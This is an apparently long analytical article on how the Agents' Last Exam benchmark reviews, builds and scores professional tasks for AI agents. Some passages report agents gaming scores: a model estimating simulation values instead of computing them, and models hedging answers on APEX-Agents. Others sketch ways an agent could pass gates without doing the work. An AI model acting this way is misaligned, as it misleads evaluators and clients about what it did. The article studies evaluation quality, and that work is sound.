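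The requirement excludes much more of some professions than of others. Preparing a tax return mostly means getting the figures right, so ALE can test most of that job. In graphic design or fashion, it can test whether an agent follows a specification, but much of the work is deciding what the specification should be. Equal scores in accounting and fashion therefore wouldn't mean that agents were equally close to doing both jobs.

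## How submissions were reviewed and turned into runnable tasks

An expert's proposal was a written description and some files. Before it could enter the exam, it had to pass a first review, engineers had to turn it into a program, and a committee of experts had to approve the result. Sun and colleagues describe each stage but publish almost nothing on how many mistakes the reviewers found or missed.

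### First-pass review

The first review uses verdicts taken from academic conferences: major revision, minor revision, borderline accept, accept and strong accept. A proposal that needs revision goes back to the expert, who can edit and resubmit it.

The list has no "reject" because Sun renamed it. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun said that "major revision" was originally "reject" and "minor revision" was "minor reject", and that people feel better about a revision than a rejection. The new names make the verdicts harder to interpret, because "major revision" could mean that a good project lacks an important file or that the reviewers don't think the idea can work at all.

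Sun also said that an AI-assisted review filters out poor submissions before engineers and then experts look at the rest. The paper doesn't mention AI at this stage, and Sun didn't name the model or say how often people checked its decisions. A model can probably detect that a proposal has no input files or that the whole task is a single action. It is less likely to flag a procedure that a mould designer wouldn't really use. If experts only see tasks at the end, as Sun's account suggests, engineers could spend days building a task with an unrealistic procedure before another specialist notices. A mistaken rejection does less harm, since the expert who submitted the proposal can revise and resubmit it.

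Sun and colleagues chart the review verdicts for the 960 external submissions, but the chart can't show how selective the review was. Those submissions are already part of the 1,490 instances, so the chart presumably leaves out proposals that experts abandoned after a bad review. Calculating an acceptance rate would require the total number of proposals received, which the paper doesn't give.

Someone has to build a proposed task to find out whether the files open, the software runs and the expert's answer is correct, because even a careful reader can't tell from the proposal.

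### Writing the program and the dry run

Engineers write each task as a file called main.py, which has three functions. In the injection-moulding task, they work roughly like this:

1. load() supplies the description that the agent will read, along with the type of machine the task needs.
2. start() copies the mould project, the process settings and the empty results template onto the machine and opens Moldex3D, so that every agent begins from the same state.
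3. evaluate() runs after the agent stops. It compares the agent's numbers with the expert's hidden ones and returns a score between 0 and 1.

The instances of a workflow share evaluate(), so a mistake in the scoring program for gcode would affect all 18 workpieces, while a mistake in one reference shape would affect only one. Verifying all 18 means checking every reference, which is much more work than reading the program once.

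The engineers then review the task and do a dry run. If they find a gap in its logic or a missing dependency, the system automatically emails the expert and sends back the task's log. Dry runs are good at exposing practical faults, such as a missing plug-in or a project saved in the wrong version of the software, which the expert may not have noticed because everything works on their own computer.

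Sun and colleagues don't say exactly what a dry run includes. A simple one would check that the task starts and that the scoring program returns a number. A better one would also submit the expert's reference output as if an agent had produced it, then a deliberately damaged copy, and check that only the first earns full credit. Neither would reveal a wrong reference, because the program would be comparing the expert's answer with itself.

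Engineers can also introduce mistakes. An expert may write that a simulated part should closely match the reference. The engineer then has to turn "closely" into a distance in millimetres, and the program will run even if that distance is badly chosen.

Snorkel AI wrote at the launch that the team also runs frontier agents on finished tasks before release to calibrate their difficulty. Sun and colleagues mention pilot runs, which helped task authors decide what to check in work that a language model marks. Agent runs could expose faults that a dry run misses, because an agent goes through much more of a task than an engineer who only starts it and checks the scoring. For example, if the agent's output looks right but scores zero, the scoring program may be wrong. Sun and colleagues don't say whether anyone examined the pilot runs for such cases.

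### Final quality control

In the final review, the expert committee checks whether the reference output is correct, whether the scoring bounds are reasonable, and whether the agent has enough information to finish. Reviewers also check the weight of each part of the score, and turn back tasks whose only proposed grader is a language model's general opinion. If they find any problem, they return the task for changes.

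Radiologists can disagree about which box is better on some of the nine chest X-rays in the radiology task. A reviewer who sees the reference output first may find all nine of its choices reasonable, but one who chooses independently might differ on two or three. Only an independent review would show that the task marks a defensible answer as wrong. Sun and colleagues don't say which kind of review the committee did.

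The moulding task's 1% scoring bound is too narrow if correct simulations can vary by more than that, because good work will fail, and too loose if an agent can get within 1% by guessing. When Claude Opus 4.7 attempted this task, it estimated some values instead of taking them from a completed simulation, and still scored 48%. The credit may have come from other values or from the saved project, so this doesn't prove that the bound is too loose, but a reviewer should look into cases like this.

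Bounds can also be wrong in non-numerical ways. Scale AI's *verifier design for cua*, which compares ways to score agents that use computers, lists two weaknesses of scoring programs: they miss anything they weren't written to check, and they can fail an agent that takes a different but equally valid route. A reviewer has to anticipate what an agent might do, which is harder than checking what the expert did.

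Evidence from programming suggests that this matters. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, read code changes written by agents for their *Research Update* (2025) and judged whether a project could accept them without substantial extra work. Changes that passed the automatic tests often fell short because of poor documentation, too few tests or code that was hard to maintain. Sun and colleagues don't report a similar review of ALE outputs that earned full credit, so we don't know how often a client could use them.

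**The information given to the agent.** The animation task requires a skeleton whose 19 bones have specific names, so an agent that didn't receive the names would fail however well it animated the singer. Reviewers can catch an omission like this by comparing the scoring program with the description. Ambiguous wording is harder to spot, especially for someone who already knows the intended answer.

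The visual-effects task with the bird shows that it can be hard to tell an ambiguous task from a bad attempt. Opus 4.7 produced a plausible video of a bird against the sky, but it scored zero because the composition didn't match the reference picture. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent misunderstood what it saw. They may well be right, but unclear instructions could also explain the result. If a professional editor made the same mistake with the same materials, the instructions would be the more likely cause.

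The effectiveness of the final review also depends on who did it, but Sun and colleagues don't say who was on the committee. If they mean the 15-person advisory committee, each member would have had to review about 78 of the 1,167 admitted instances, many outside their field, even with only one reviewer per instance. The contributing experts probably reviewed one another's work, since the paper calls this stage peer review. That would have divided the work more sensibly, but small fields may not have had a second expert.

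### Faulty tasks can look like hard ones

Most of the scoring programs first check that every reference file is present, and return zero if one is missing. This is a sensible precaution against inflated scores, but it means an agent could do everything right and still get zero because of a mistake in the setup. In a table of results, that zero looks the same as a zero for a task the agent couldn't do.

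Sun and colleagues' analysis of failures would not necessarily separate agent errors from faulty tasks. They had OpenAI's Codex write a report on each task that Opus 4.7 failed in Claude Code, then had GPT-4o sort the reports by cause. Excluding timeouts, they attribute 47% of the failures to a wrong strategy or giving up early, 31% to missing knowledge or invented results, and 22% to errors in carrying out the work. Their categories included technical problems outside the agent's control, such as a broken connection to the screen, but not a wrong reference or an unfair scoring rule.

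GPT-4o would therefore have had to put a failure caused by a faulty task in another category. If an expert's reference number was wrong, for instance, GPT-4o might have classified a correct answer as a gap in the agent's knowledge. Codex was also unlikely to detect such faults. It was told to infer the marking criteria from the record of the run, so it apparently didn't have the scoring program to check.

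Later results show that at least six of the 38 hardest tasks can be completed. Snorkel AI lists a 15.8% pass rate for Claude Opus 5.5 on this group, which amounts to six tasks, so the scoring programs for those six accept at least one answer. Most agents had passed none of the 38 in the paper's main results, but the later passes show that low pass rates in June didn't mean the whole group was broken. A task that no agent has passed may still be faulty, although high partial scores make some kinds of fault less likely. Even when an agent passes a task, the scoring program may be too lenient.

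### No second solver and no human baseline

The best test of a task would be to give it to another specialist. METR did this for tasks it paid outside contributors to write. Its guide for them, *Quality Assurance*, asks for a trial in which a person attempts the task with the same resources as an agent. That person must be fairly skilled in the field, must not have written the task, and must know nothing about the intended solution beyond what is in the prompt. In most cases, METR wouldn't pay for a task without a documented trial.

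Sun and colleagues report no trials of this kind. A trial would test all three things that the final review covers, because the second expert would have to understand the instructions, produce an answer independently and submit it to the scoring program. This would be much stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion that the task looks sound. A trial could still miss problems, since two accountants might share the same misconception, and one success wouldn't show that the program accepts every valid method.

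Trials would also have produced a human baseline, the score that people in the field get under the same conditions. Opus 4.7 scored 33% on the X-ray task, which is a bad result if other radiologists typically score 95%. If they score 60% because the choices are debatable, the gap is much smaller and nobody should expect an agent to reach 100%. On the exam as a whole, too, a perfect score may be more than a competent professional would get.

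Sun and colleagues don't report measured completion times. They asked for projects that took experts days or weeks, but that time may have included collecting data, talking to a client or waiting for approval. The ALE version of a project starts with the files ready and the goal written down, so it could take much less time. Without measurements, a pass doesn't show that an agent has done a week's work, and it is hard to compare the agent's cost with a professional's.

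The likely reason for leaving out the trials is the time they would take. At one working day for each of the 960 workflows, they would take one person about four years, and several times that if each task takes days. But the team could have tested a sample. If it had checked 50 randomly chosen tasks and found five faulty, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. That is imprecise, but it would at least distinguish an exam with a few bad tasks from one with hundreds.

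Sun and colleagues give no error rate for the admitted tasks. Snorkel AI says that domain experts validated the tasks before inclusion, but that doesn't show how well the validation worked.

Agents' Last Exam also doesn't report how often two reviewers agreed about the same task. Low agreement would mean that admission depended heavily on who reviewed a proposal. Even high agreement could partly reflect chance, since two reviewers who each accepted 90% of tasks at random would agree 82% of the time. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published an agreement figure for their model's labels.

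### Checks from outside

The code for the public tasks is open, so anyone can look for errors in their scoring programs. The builders also publish the task descriptions and input files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. To get the reference outputs, people have to log in, accept terms of use and wait for manual approval. This helps keep the answers away from developers who might train on them, but it also slows independent checks and lets the builders decide who can do them. No outside audit of the tasks appears to have been published.

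Some faults in a test appear only once new models take it. In July, Mercor (2026) discovered that models were raising their scores on its APEX-Agents benchmark by hedging their answers. It called this "scattergunning", removed some scores, and released a corrected version that no longer rewards hedging. The rankings below first place changed. Reviewers could easily have missed this before release, because a professional who writes a reference answer has no reason to hedge.

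ALE could face the same kind of surprise, particularly where authors based their checks on the mistakes of earlier agents. Its builders have not published a comparable account of faults found after release. They may have removed some faults when they cut the number of public tasks for V1.1, but Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives no reason for the cut.

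## How an agent's work is scored

When an agent stops, the task's evaluate() function opens the files the agent has left and returns a score between 0 and 1. An agent that reaches the five-hour time limit also gets a score, based on whatever it has saved by then. Sun and colleagues report that 3.8% of runs ended this way, and that these runs averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest.

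The scoring function runs comparisons on the agent's files and combines the results into a score. Task authors choose a method for each of these two steps from a short list, because no single measure would suit both a tax return and a 3D model.

### Seven kinds of comparison

Sun and colleagues list seven kinds of comparison. Most workflows use at least two of them.

| Kind | What the grader compares | Example task | Grader |
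|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | A short answer with a stored fingerprint of the right one | Find the secret text in a puzzle program | Code |
| Table of values | Each field with an expected value and a tolerance | Turn a company's annual report into structured accounts | Code |
| Shape | The surface of a 3D object with a reference surface | Plan the cutting of a part (gcode) | Code |
| Appearance | Pictures of the result with reference pictures | Rebuild the game mota.exe | Vision model |
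| Behaviour | The state of a system after a fixed series of inputs | Simulate a building's energy use | Code |
| Written text | A report with a rubric | Write the text of an equity research summary | Language model |
| Working program | The program's results with those expected on hidden test data | Build a pipeline that cleans and loads data | Code |

In the puzzle task, the scoring program stores only a hash of the right answer, an unreadable string of fixed length that a standard function computes from the answer. It hashes the agent's answer the same way and checks whether the two match. One wrong letter produces a completely different hash, so a near miss earns nothing.

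An agent can earn partial credit on a table. Each row of the reference gives a field, its correct value and the allowed error, and the agent is scored field by field. This is the usual method in finance and accounting.

Comparing behaviour can reveal mistakes that don't show in a picture. Two models of a building may look identical on screen even though one has the wrong insulation, but simulating both over the same winter would give different results.

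The equity research task mixes methods. Code checks the figures in the agent's workbook, and a language model marks the written part.

For 88.5% of the workflows with public code, the computer that manages the test copies over the agent's files and runs the scoring itself. Outsiders can repeat this scoring from saved files if the builders have approved their access to the reference outputs. For the other 11.5%, scoring runs on the agent's machine because it uses software installed there. For example, repeating the gcode scoring requires PowerMill.

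### Four ways of combining the results

The most common method is gate-and-score. A gate is a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a file opens or whether a cutting tool avoids a collision. Work that fails the gate scores zero; otherwise, the program then measures its quality.

A weighted rubric multiplies each of several measures by a weight that an expert chose, then adds the results. Checklist averaging gives the share of yes-or-no questions answered "yes", so four out of five is 0.8. File-by-file averaging suits tasks where the agent delivers a folder of similar files, such as edited photographs. The program pairs each file with its reference, scores every pair and takes the mean. If nine of ten photographs are perfect and the tenth is missing, the mean could be 90% or 100%, depending on whether the program counts the missing file as zero or leaves it out.

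Sun and colleagues estimated how common gates are by searching the public scoring programs for places where they return zero before the main calculation. The great majority had at least two. But most programs return zero both when a reference file is missing and when the agent has produced no output. Those two checks alone would meet that count, so the estimate doesn't show how many tasks have a gate that tests the quality of the work.

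### A worked example

The gcode workflow combines a gate with a weighted rubric. The scoring program first checks in PowerMill whether the tool would collide with anything or gouge the part. If it wouldn't, the program simulates the cutting and measures the distance between the resulting surface and the reference surface at 10,000 points. The score is then:

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

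If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.845. A single collision would reduce the score for the same surface to 0.

A point within 0.3 mm is also within 2.0 mm, so it counts in both shares and earns full credit. A point between the two limits earns 30% of full credit, and a point beyond 2.0 mm earns none. In the example, 80% of the points earn full credit and another 15% earn 30% of it, which again gives 0.845.

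The gate makes sense for this task, because a collision can wreck the tool, the part or the machine, and a machinist could not use a tool path that was only mostly correct. The surface measure is less closely tied to usefulness. An agent that forgot a bolt hole making up 1% of the sampled surface, but got everything else right, would score about 0.99 even though the part might be scrap.

### Full pass rate and mean score

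Sun and colleagues report two averages, the full pass rate and the mean score. The full pass rate is the share of tasks that earn full credit, while the mean score also counts partial credit. If the gcode scoring rule is taken literally, full credit requires every sampled point to be within 0.3 mm. An agent that scored 0.845 on all 18 workpieces would therefore have a mean score of 84.5% and a full pass rate of zero.

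Real results differ by less than that, but the gap is still large. It also varies between agents, as an earlier snapshot of Snorkel AI's leaderboard for V1.1 shows. Since a passed task counts as 1 in both averages, the average score on the tasks an agent did not pass is (mean score − pass rate) / (1 − pass rate). The last column gives this figure:

| Agent | Tasks passed, of 122 | Pass rate | Mean score | Average on tasks not passed |
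|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | 56 | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 37 | 30.3% | 48.4% | 26% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Codex | 36 | 29.5% | 58.9% | 42% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed one more task than MiniMax M3.1 Flash, but its mean score was more than ten points lower because it usually fell much further short of full credit on the tasks it didn't pass. Pass rate and mean score therefore rank the two models in opposite order.

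Pass counts and mean scores also rank models differently on the hardest group of tasks in the first version. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 with five passes out of 38 and GPT-6 Astra with four, but Claude Opus 5 has the lower mean score, 19.7% compared with 27.4%.

The pass rate is more useful to someone who wants to use an agent's work without correcting it. The mean score is better for tracking progress on tasks that agents rarely finish, and for someone who plans to correct the work. But it is harder to interpret, because partial credit means different things in different tasks.

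### Three tasks and their scores

Sun and colleagues describe several runs in detail, all by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Three of them scored low, each for a different reason.

In the injection-moulding task, the agent had to simulate in Moldex3D how the plastic fills the mould, packs, cools and warps, and report the results. The score is zero if the results file is missing, unreadable or completely blank. Otherwise, the program checks whether each number is within 1% of a hidden reference value. If the correct clamping force were 500 tonnes, the program would accept anything from 495 to 505. When the numbers are poor, the agent can still earn a little credit for its saved project.

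The agent, which had estimated some of its values, scored 0.4762. This matches 10/21 to four decimal places, so perhaps ten of 21 equally weighted numbers were close enough. The program checks how close each number is, not how the agent got it, so a lucky estimate would count as much as a simulated value.

The orchestral task starts from a recording and a brief that specifies the title, the composer, a tempo of 140 and 27 instruments. The agent must deliver a printable score as a PDF, a MIDI file (which stores the notes as data) and a screenshot of the score in notation software. If any of the three is missing, the agent scores zero. Otherwise, pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and instrument choice and page layout for 10% each. The scoring program matches the MIDI file's tracks with those of a reference, aligns the notes to a common grid and compares them.

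The agent exported the MIDI file, but Sun and colleagues could not confirm the PDF or the screenshot. The agent scored 0, and the program never compared its notes with the reference, even though the pitches, rhythms, dynamics and instruments in the MIDI file account for 90% of the marks. The score therefore does not reflect the quality of the transcription.

The agent scored 0.333 on the radiology task, where it had to choose the better of two boxes on each of nine chest X-rays. If the images count equally, it got three right. If the two boxes are the only options, random guessing would average 4.5 correct answers and would get three or fewer about a quarter of the time. The partial credit is therefore not evidence that the agent could read the images.

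Guessing affects the full pass rate much less, since someone tossing a coin would get all nine right only about once in 512 attempts. It also matters much less in the moulding task, where a guess would rarely land within 1% of the right number. The mean score combines the scores of 0.476 and 0.333 as if they measured the same thing, but the first probably reflects some real success with the simulation and the second may reflect none.

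### Where a model does the judging

Sun and colleagues use code rather than language or vision models to judge work wherever code can do the job. One reason is that companies keep updating these models, and a new version could score the same work differently and change the ranking of agents without anyone noticing. Another is that a general question like "does this look right?" doesn't separate almost correct work from correct work, and that is where precision matters most in a hard benchmark. Anyone with the necessary files can also rerun code without paying for a model.

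"Agents' Last Exam" measured how closely its tasks followed this rule by searching the public task code for calls to its standard judging functions. It found that 93.2% of the workflows used only code and 6.8% used a model, which is about ten workflows if the public code covers about 150. The true share that used a model could be slightly higher, because a program that called a model in some other way would have counted as code. The search didn't cover the private tasks.

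Most of the exceptions are creative work, such as animation, music production and 3D models for games. For these, the task author writes narrow yes-or-no questions, and code turns the answers into a score. In the task to rebuild mota.exe, a vision model decides from a screenshot whether the agent built the game in RPG Maker XP. The question includes an instruction to look for an orange circle in the top-left corner of the window. Other questions ask whether the map and the player's status match the original game.

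Some questions are meant to catch shortcuts. In one game-modelling task, the agent must make a simpler version of a detailed 3D object. The questions cover both whether the new object keeps the original's shape and whether it is simpler, because otherwise an agent could resubmit the original and get a perfect match.

Some questions are narrower than others. A model can check for an orange circle with little room for opinion. But in a task to restore the missing parts of a 3D object, one question is "Is the part placement and alignment correct enough to pass?" and another is whether the whole object is coherent and complete enough, so the model has to decide how much is enough. Sun and colleagues argue that this wording makes the model compare the work with a fixed reference instead of giving a general opinion. The reference does help, but the question about the whole object is close to the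 kind they say they reject.

Long checklists also make a full pass sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge model answered each question correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, a perfect submission would get "yes" on all ten questions only about 60% of the time, though its average score would still be 95%.

Sun and colleagues record the judge model and its prompt with each result, so they can recalculate the score from the saved files. This makes the scoring easier to check, but they may not get the same score if the provider withdraws the model or the model's output varies between runs.

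### How deterministic the exam is

Descriptions of the exam often leave out these exceptions. On the pages for both versions, Snorkel AI says it uses "deterministic graders, not LLM-as-a-judge". Deterministic graders always give the same input the same score. In its launch announcement, the company also called the tasks "code-graded" and "fully reproducible". Sun and colleagues list the method as "deterministic scripts" in their table of benchmarks, although they explain the model judges at length elsewhere in the paper.

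The game task has a definite right answer, but its scoring isn't fully deterministic, because the grader replays the game and a vision model then judges the screenshots. The task therefore doesn't fit these descriptions neatly. Sun and colleagues use it as their example of a verifiable task, and in the Snorkel AI talk, Sun also used it to show how to make a creative task deterministic.

Scoring is mostly deterministic. The tasks judged by a model are too few to matter for most purposes, but they could affect the order of the leading agents. In the earlier V1.1 snapshot, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 53 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 52. If V1.1 has the same share of model-judged tasks as the public code, a model judges about eight of its 122 tasks, and one different verdict could change the order.

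### Whether gates hide useful work

The orchestral task shows that gates can hide useful work. A client who needed a printed score could rightly complain about the missing PDF, but could probably make one from a good MIDI file fairly quickly. The missing screenshot wouldn't matter to the client.

Sun and colleagues' analysis of failures suggests that such problems are fairly common. Excluding timeouts, they attribute 10% of Opus 4.7's failures to output in the wrong format, place or structure, and another 17% to stopping early or not delivering everything. The agent may have done most of the work in some of these runs. A scoring program that looks for an exact filename will treat a misnamed file as missing, even though a person could fix the name in seconds.

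Strict scoring is still reasonable, because the agent is told which files it has to deliver, and in an automated process a misnamed file would also make the next program fail. But readers can't tell from the scores alone which agents are close to succeeding.

Some tasks reduce this problem by rewarding intermediate steps. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun gave the example of a task that begins with downloading a file. The agent earns some credit for the download even if everything after it fails. But a client has little use for a downloaded file, so this credit can make an agent look more useful than it is. Whether an incomplete job scores 0 or 0.3 depends partly on the scoring method the task's author chose.

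### Whether gates stop superficial copies

Gates are also meant to stop an agent from earning credit for something that only resembles the right result. The visual-effects task with the bird has such a gate. The program samples frames from the agent's video, checks that the bird is still intact, and measures how well the outlines overlap with those in the reference. A vision model also has to confirm that the agent removed the green background. Without that check, an agent could earn credit by submitting the original clip, in which the bird's outline is already perfect.

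Other gates are easier to get past. In a sound-design task, a vision model checks a screenshot for a synthesizer or a music-production program, and then for signs that someone has worked on the project. The screenshot doesn't prove that the sound came from the program, so an agent could open a demonstration project included with the software, take a screenshot of it and make the sound in some other way.

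The gcode gate wouldn't stop an agent that made no cuts, because a tool that never moves can't hit anything. The surface measure would have to lower that agent's score, and it might not lower it to zero. If 40% of the uncut block's surface already matched the finished part, the agent could score at least 0.40 for doing nothing, unless another check prevented it. That score would still be far from a full pass.

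Several of these gates require evidence of a particular method, which fits poorly with the exam's policy of letting agents work however they like. An agent that wrote a perfect orchestral score with a script would get zero unless it also supplied a screenshot of the score in notation software. The game assignment requires RPG Maker XP, so checking for it is reasonable. The orchestral screenshot is harder to defend, except as a precaution against copied work.

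The agent found a Dorico project that matched the brief and exported the MIDI file. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the project already contained the music. If it did, the strict gate kept the agent from earning marks for someone else's transcription.

### Tasks with several valid answers

Many professional problems have more than one good solution, so the team sets acceptable ranges for numbers and checks conditions on designs and tool paths. For tasks with a few distinct solutions, it keeps a pool of acceptable answers, Sun said in the talk.

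A pool of accepted answers works well when an expert can list all the valid ones. If there are two correct ways to classify a payment, for instance, the program can accept either. But if a third is also correct and the expert hasn't thought of it, an agent that chooses it will lose credit. Checking whether an answer meets certain conditions is fairer to agents that find unexpected solutions, but it can accept a bad solution if the author has left out a condition.

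Mercor mostly took the opposite approach when it revised its APEX-Agents benchmark. Its experts checked that each task had a single, well-specified correct answer, and added information to the files where a task was too vague. This makes the marking fairer but removes some of the uncertainty that professionals face. ALE does something similar when it has an agent match a reference picture or copy an existing game.

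Accepting several answers also lets agents hedge. Models did this on APEX-Agents, where Mercor's new judge gives no credit for a hedged rubric item. Most ALE tasks are less exposed to hedging because a cell in a results file holds only one number. In the puzzle task, the program checks "every candidate" against the stored hash, which may mean that an agent can submit a list of guesses. That wouldn't help much when the number of possible answers is enormous.

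### Comparison with human graders

The human experts who grade GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can notice things that aren't in a rubric. A machinist would see that the bolt hole was missing, and a musician could open the MIDI file and judge the transcription. Experts can also recognise a good solution that the task's author didn't expect, and judge original design or persuasive writing, which ALE mostly leaves out.

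Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the first version lists 45 combinations of model and harness, each tested on about 147 tasks, for a total of more than 6,600 pieces of work. If an expert took half an hour to grade each one, the grading would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. No single person could do it, because the tasks come from 55 fields. A scoring program takes a lot of work to write, but once written it can grade more agents with very little extra work.

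Programs also apply the same standard every time. Two experts may disagree about an investment memo, and the same expert may be stricter on one day than another. Sun and colleagues worry that judge models will change between releases, and panels of people change too. If a benchmark uses different human graders next year, it will be hard to tell how much of a change in scores comes from the agents.

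A program can mark work consistently but still use the wrong standard. METR suspects that AI systems do better on work that a program can mark, so automatic scores may exaggerate how useful the systems are in practice. It thought this might help explain why two of its own results seemed to conflict. Its tests suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle software tasks that take a person about an hour, but developers in a randomised trial worked more slowly when they used AI, even though many of their tasks were about that long.

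ALE may have the same problem, because its builders selected tasks that a program could mark. The gates have the opposite effect, because they give zero to some work that a person could have used. Which effect is larger probably varies by field and can't be determined from the scores alone.

METR's manual review of agents' code, which covered 18 problems from two public projects, suggests a way to find out. ALE's builders could likewise ask specialists to grade a sample of outputs without telling them the program's scores. The sample would need to include outputs that scored zero as well as full passes, because the gates could have given zeros to usable work.

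## What machines, software and tools the agents were given

Sun and colleagues gave each agent a whole computer, with a desktop, a command line and the software for the job. The agent could use any of these, because only the finished work counted towards its score.

### A run from start to finish

Every run takes place on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a provider's server. Virtual machines are easy to copy and reset, so if an agent breaks something, the next run need not be affected.

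The task's program prepares the machine before the agent starts. Its load() function only lists the requirements, including the operating system and hardware. The start() function then connects to a machine of that type. It can copy files, install programs, and operate the keyboard and mouse, so it can leave a program open at the point where the agent's work begins. After the agent stops, evaluate() scores the result.

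Each machine has four folders:

- input, with the files the agent starts from
- software, with the programs and whatever they depend on
- output, the only place where the agent may put its work
- reference, with the expert's result

The reference folder is outside the agent's workspace, and the agent cannot access it during the run. When a task needs scoring on the agent's machine, as gcode does, evaluate() uploads the scoring scripts only after the agent has stopped.

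Agents can search the web, so hiding the folder doesn't keep them from finding an answer that is also published there. In the task to rebuild the Fama-French factors, for example, an agent might find the published monthly figures and copy them, unless the instructions or the scoring program prevent it. That task is in the hardest group, where most agents passed no tasks in the main results, so those agents don't seem to have benefited from copying. Other tasks based on published papers or datasets could have the same weakness.

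The builders' toolkit, ale_run, saves the agent's actions, logs and files from every run, according to SourcePulse's *agents-last-exam by rdi-berkeley*, a summary of the project's code repository. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun said the team shares these records with AI labs, which use them to find where their models fail.

### Machines, software and licences

The standard machine has four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop. Tasks that need a graphics processor, such as 3D rendering, run on a larger machine with an NVIDIA L4. A few heavy numerical simulations get more memory or more processor cores.

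Sun and colleagues write that all tasks run on Google Cloud, but they also mention an "Azure desktop", apparently on Microsoft's cloud service, for graphical tasks in Windows. They may have moved some tasks from one provider to the other. This would matter mainly if the machines differed in speed, since a slower machine uses up more of the agent's time.

Outsiders can also run the public tasks. SourcePulse describes a one-time set-up of about ten minutes: the user creates a Google Cloud project, copies the builders' machine images (saved copies of a computer's disk) and adds the keys for the models to be tested. Users can instead run the tasks on their own computers with Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. Agents Last Exam's *Task Data Archive* supplies the files for this, but only to people the builders have approved, because the archive includes the reference outputs. Sun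 and colleagues say a task's program works in either setting without changes. But a Linux container can't directly run a Windows program such as PowerMill, so the local option probably suits the Linux tasks best.

Agents get the software that professionals in each field use, including DaVinci Resolve for video, Dorico for musical scores, Blender for animation, KiCad for circuit boards and MicroDicom for medical scans. Snorkel AI also lists Siemens NX for 3D modelling, Unreal Engine for games and FSLeyes for brain images.

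Some of these programs, such as Blender and KiCad, are free. Others, including PowerMill, Moldex3D and Siemens NX, are commercial, and a copy may not start without a valid licence. Sun and colleagues don't explain who holds the licences or whether they cover runs by outsiders. The builders left the software folders and machine images out of Agents Last Exam's *Reference (Ground-Truth) Data*, their release of the answers. The Task Data Archive includes a software folder for some tasks, but describes the contents as "fixtures", which sounds more like supporting files than complete commercial programs.

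At the launch, Snorkel AI mentioned an "unlicensed track" alongside the difficulty tiers but didn't define it. It most likely covers tasks that people can run without buying software. If so, scores on that track would be weak evidence of how well agents perform in manufacturing and similar fields, where much of the work depends on commercial programs.

### Generalist computer-use agents

Many people use "computer-use agent" to mean a system that looks at a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard. Sun objected to this in the talk, because typing commands also counts as using a computer. The team therefore calls the systems it tests "generalist computer-use agents", meaning that they can work both on screen and by typing commands.

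Sun and colleagues divide such an agent into five layers, named after parts of the body:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Brain | The model's reasoning and planning |
| Eyes | Reading the screen from screenshots |
| Body | The loop that organises the steps of the work |
| Hands | The tools the model can call |
| Feet | The machine on which the actions take effect |

Coding agents such as SWE-agent have every layer except the one that lets them see the screen. Agents designed for screens can see, but they usually have few tools beyond the mouse and keyboard, so they can't write code or manage files over a long job.

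The layers are not very distinct. In the talk, Sun counted the virtual machine as part of the body, but the paper assigns it to the feet. Calling the machine a layer of the agent is also odd, since the exam provides it. In practice, the label just means that the team gave a desktop to harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code, which could already use files and commands.

### The tools

Tool names differ between harnesses, but the agents in the main results had roughly the same set:

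| Group | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Shell | Run commands and scripts |
| Files | Read, write and search files |
| Web | Search for pages and read them |
| Sub-agents | Start helpers, list them, wait for them and stop them |
| Keyboard (5 actions) | Type text; press a key or combination; press keys without releasing them; release them; hold them for a set time |
| Mouse (6 actions) | Move, click, drag, press a button, release it, scroll |
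| Other desktop actions (3) | Take a screenshot, find the cursor, wait |

The last three rows contain the 14 desktop actions that Sun and colleagues added. To press a button on the screen, the agent takes a screenshot, works out the button's coordinates, clicks there and usually takes another screenshot to check the result. One line of a script can replace dozens of these steps. Sun estimated that agents currently work about 50 times slower through graphical software than through commands.

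A sub-agent is a helper with its own record of the conversation. It might search a large folder and return a short summary, which saves space in the main agent's record. If that record still grows too long for the model to take in, the harness clears old tool results, has a model summarise earlier parts of the work, and as a last resort cuts the text to fit. The agent may then lose a detail it needs hours later, such as the exact name of an output file.

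Some models can't process images, so the team gave them a visual sub-agent, a second model that can. The main model tells the sub-agent what to do on the screen, and the sub-agent carries out the clicks and reports back. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 worked this way, so each of their scores reflects the work of two models.

Being unable to process images doesn't seem to have been a great handicap. In OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can't process them, passed 12.4% of the tasks with its helper, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can, passed 9.9%. DeepSeek may be better at the rest of the work, and agents of all kinds used the desktop less than you would expect from the tasks.

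### Why agents mostly used commands

Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, or about 52 of the 152 in the main results. But most agents mainly used commands and scripts, so desktop actions made up only a small share of what they did.

Writing a script instead of using the professional program can be sensible. The agents that skipped the 3D brain viewer still passed, and a client who needs the right file has little reason to care how an agent made it. But Sun and colleagues write that agents without enough specialist knowledge tend to improvise a script when they should use the professional program. For example, a script can't easily replace Moldex3D's simulation of flowing plastic, though it can edit a table of results.

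Sun and colleagues don't report separate pass rates for graphical tasks, but their results for ALE-CLI, a subset of 105 Linux tasks that an agent can attempt without a desktop, allow a rough comparison. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.3% of this subset and 24.0% of the whole public set, so it must have passed about 26% of the other 47 tasks. Those tasks presumably run on Windows, and they were no harder for this agent than the command-line subset.

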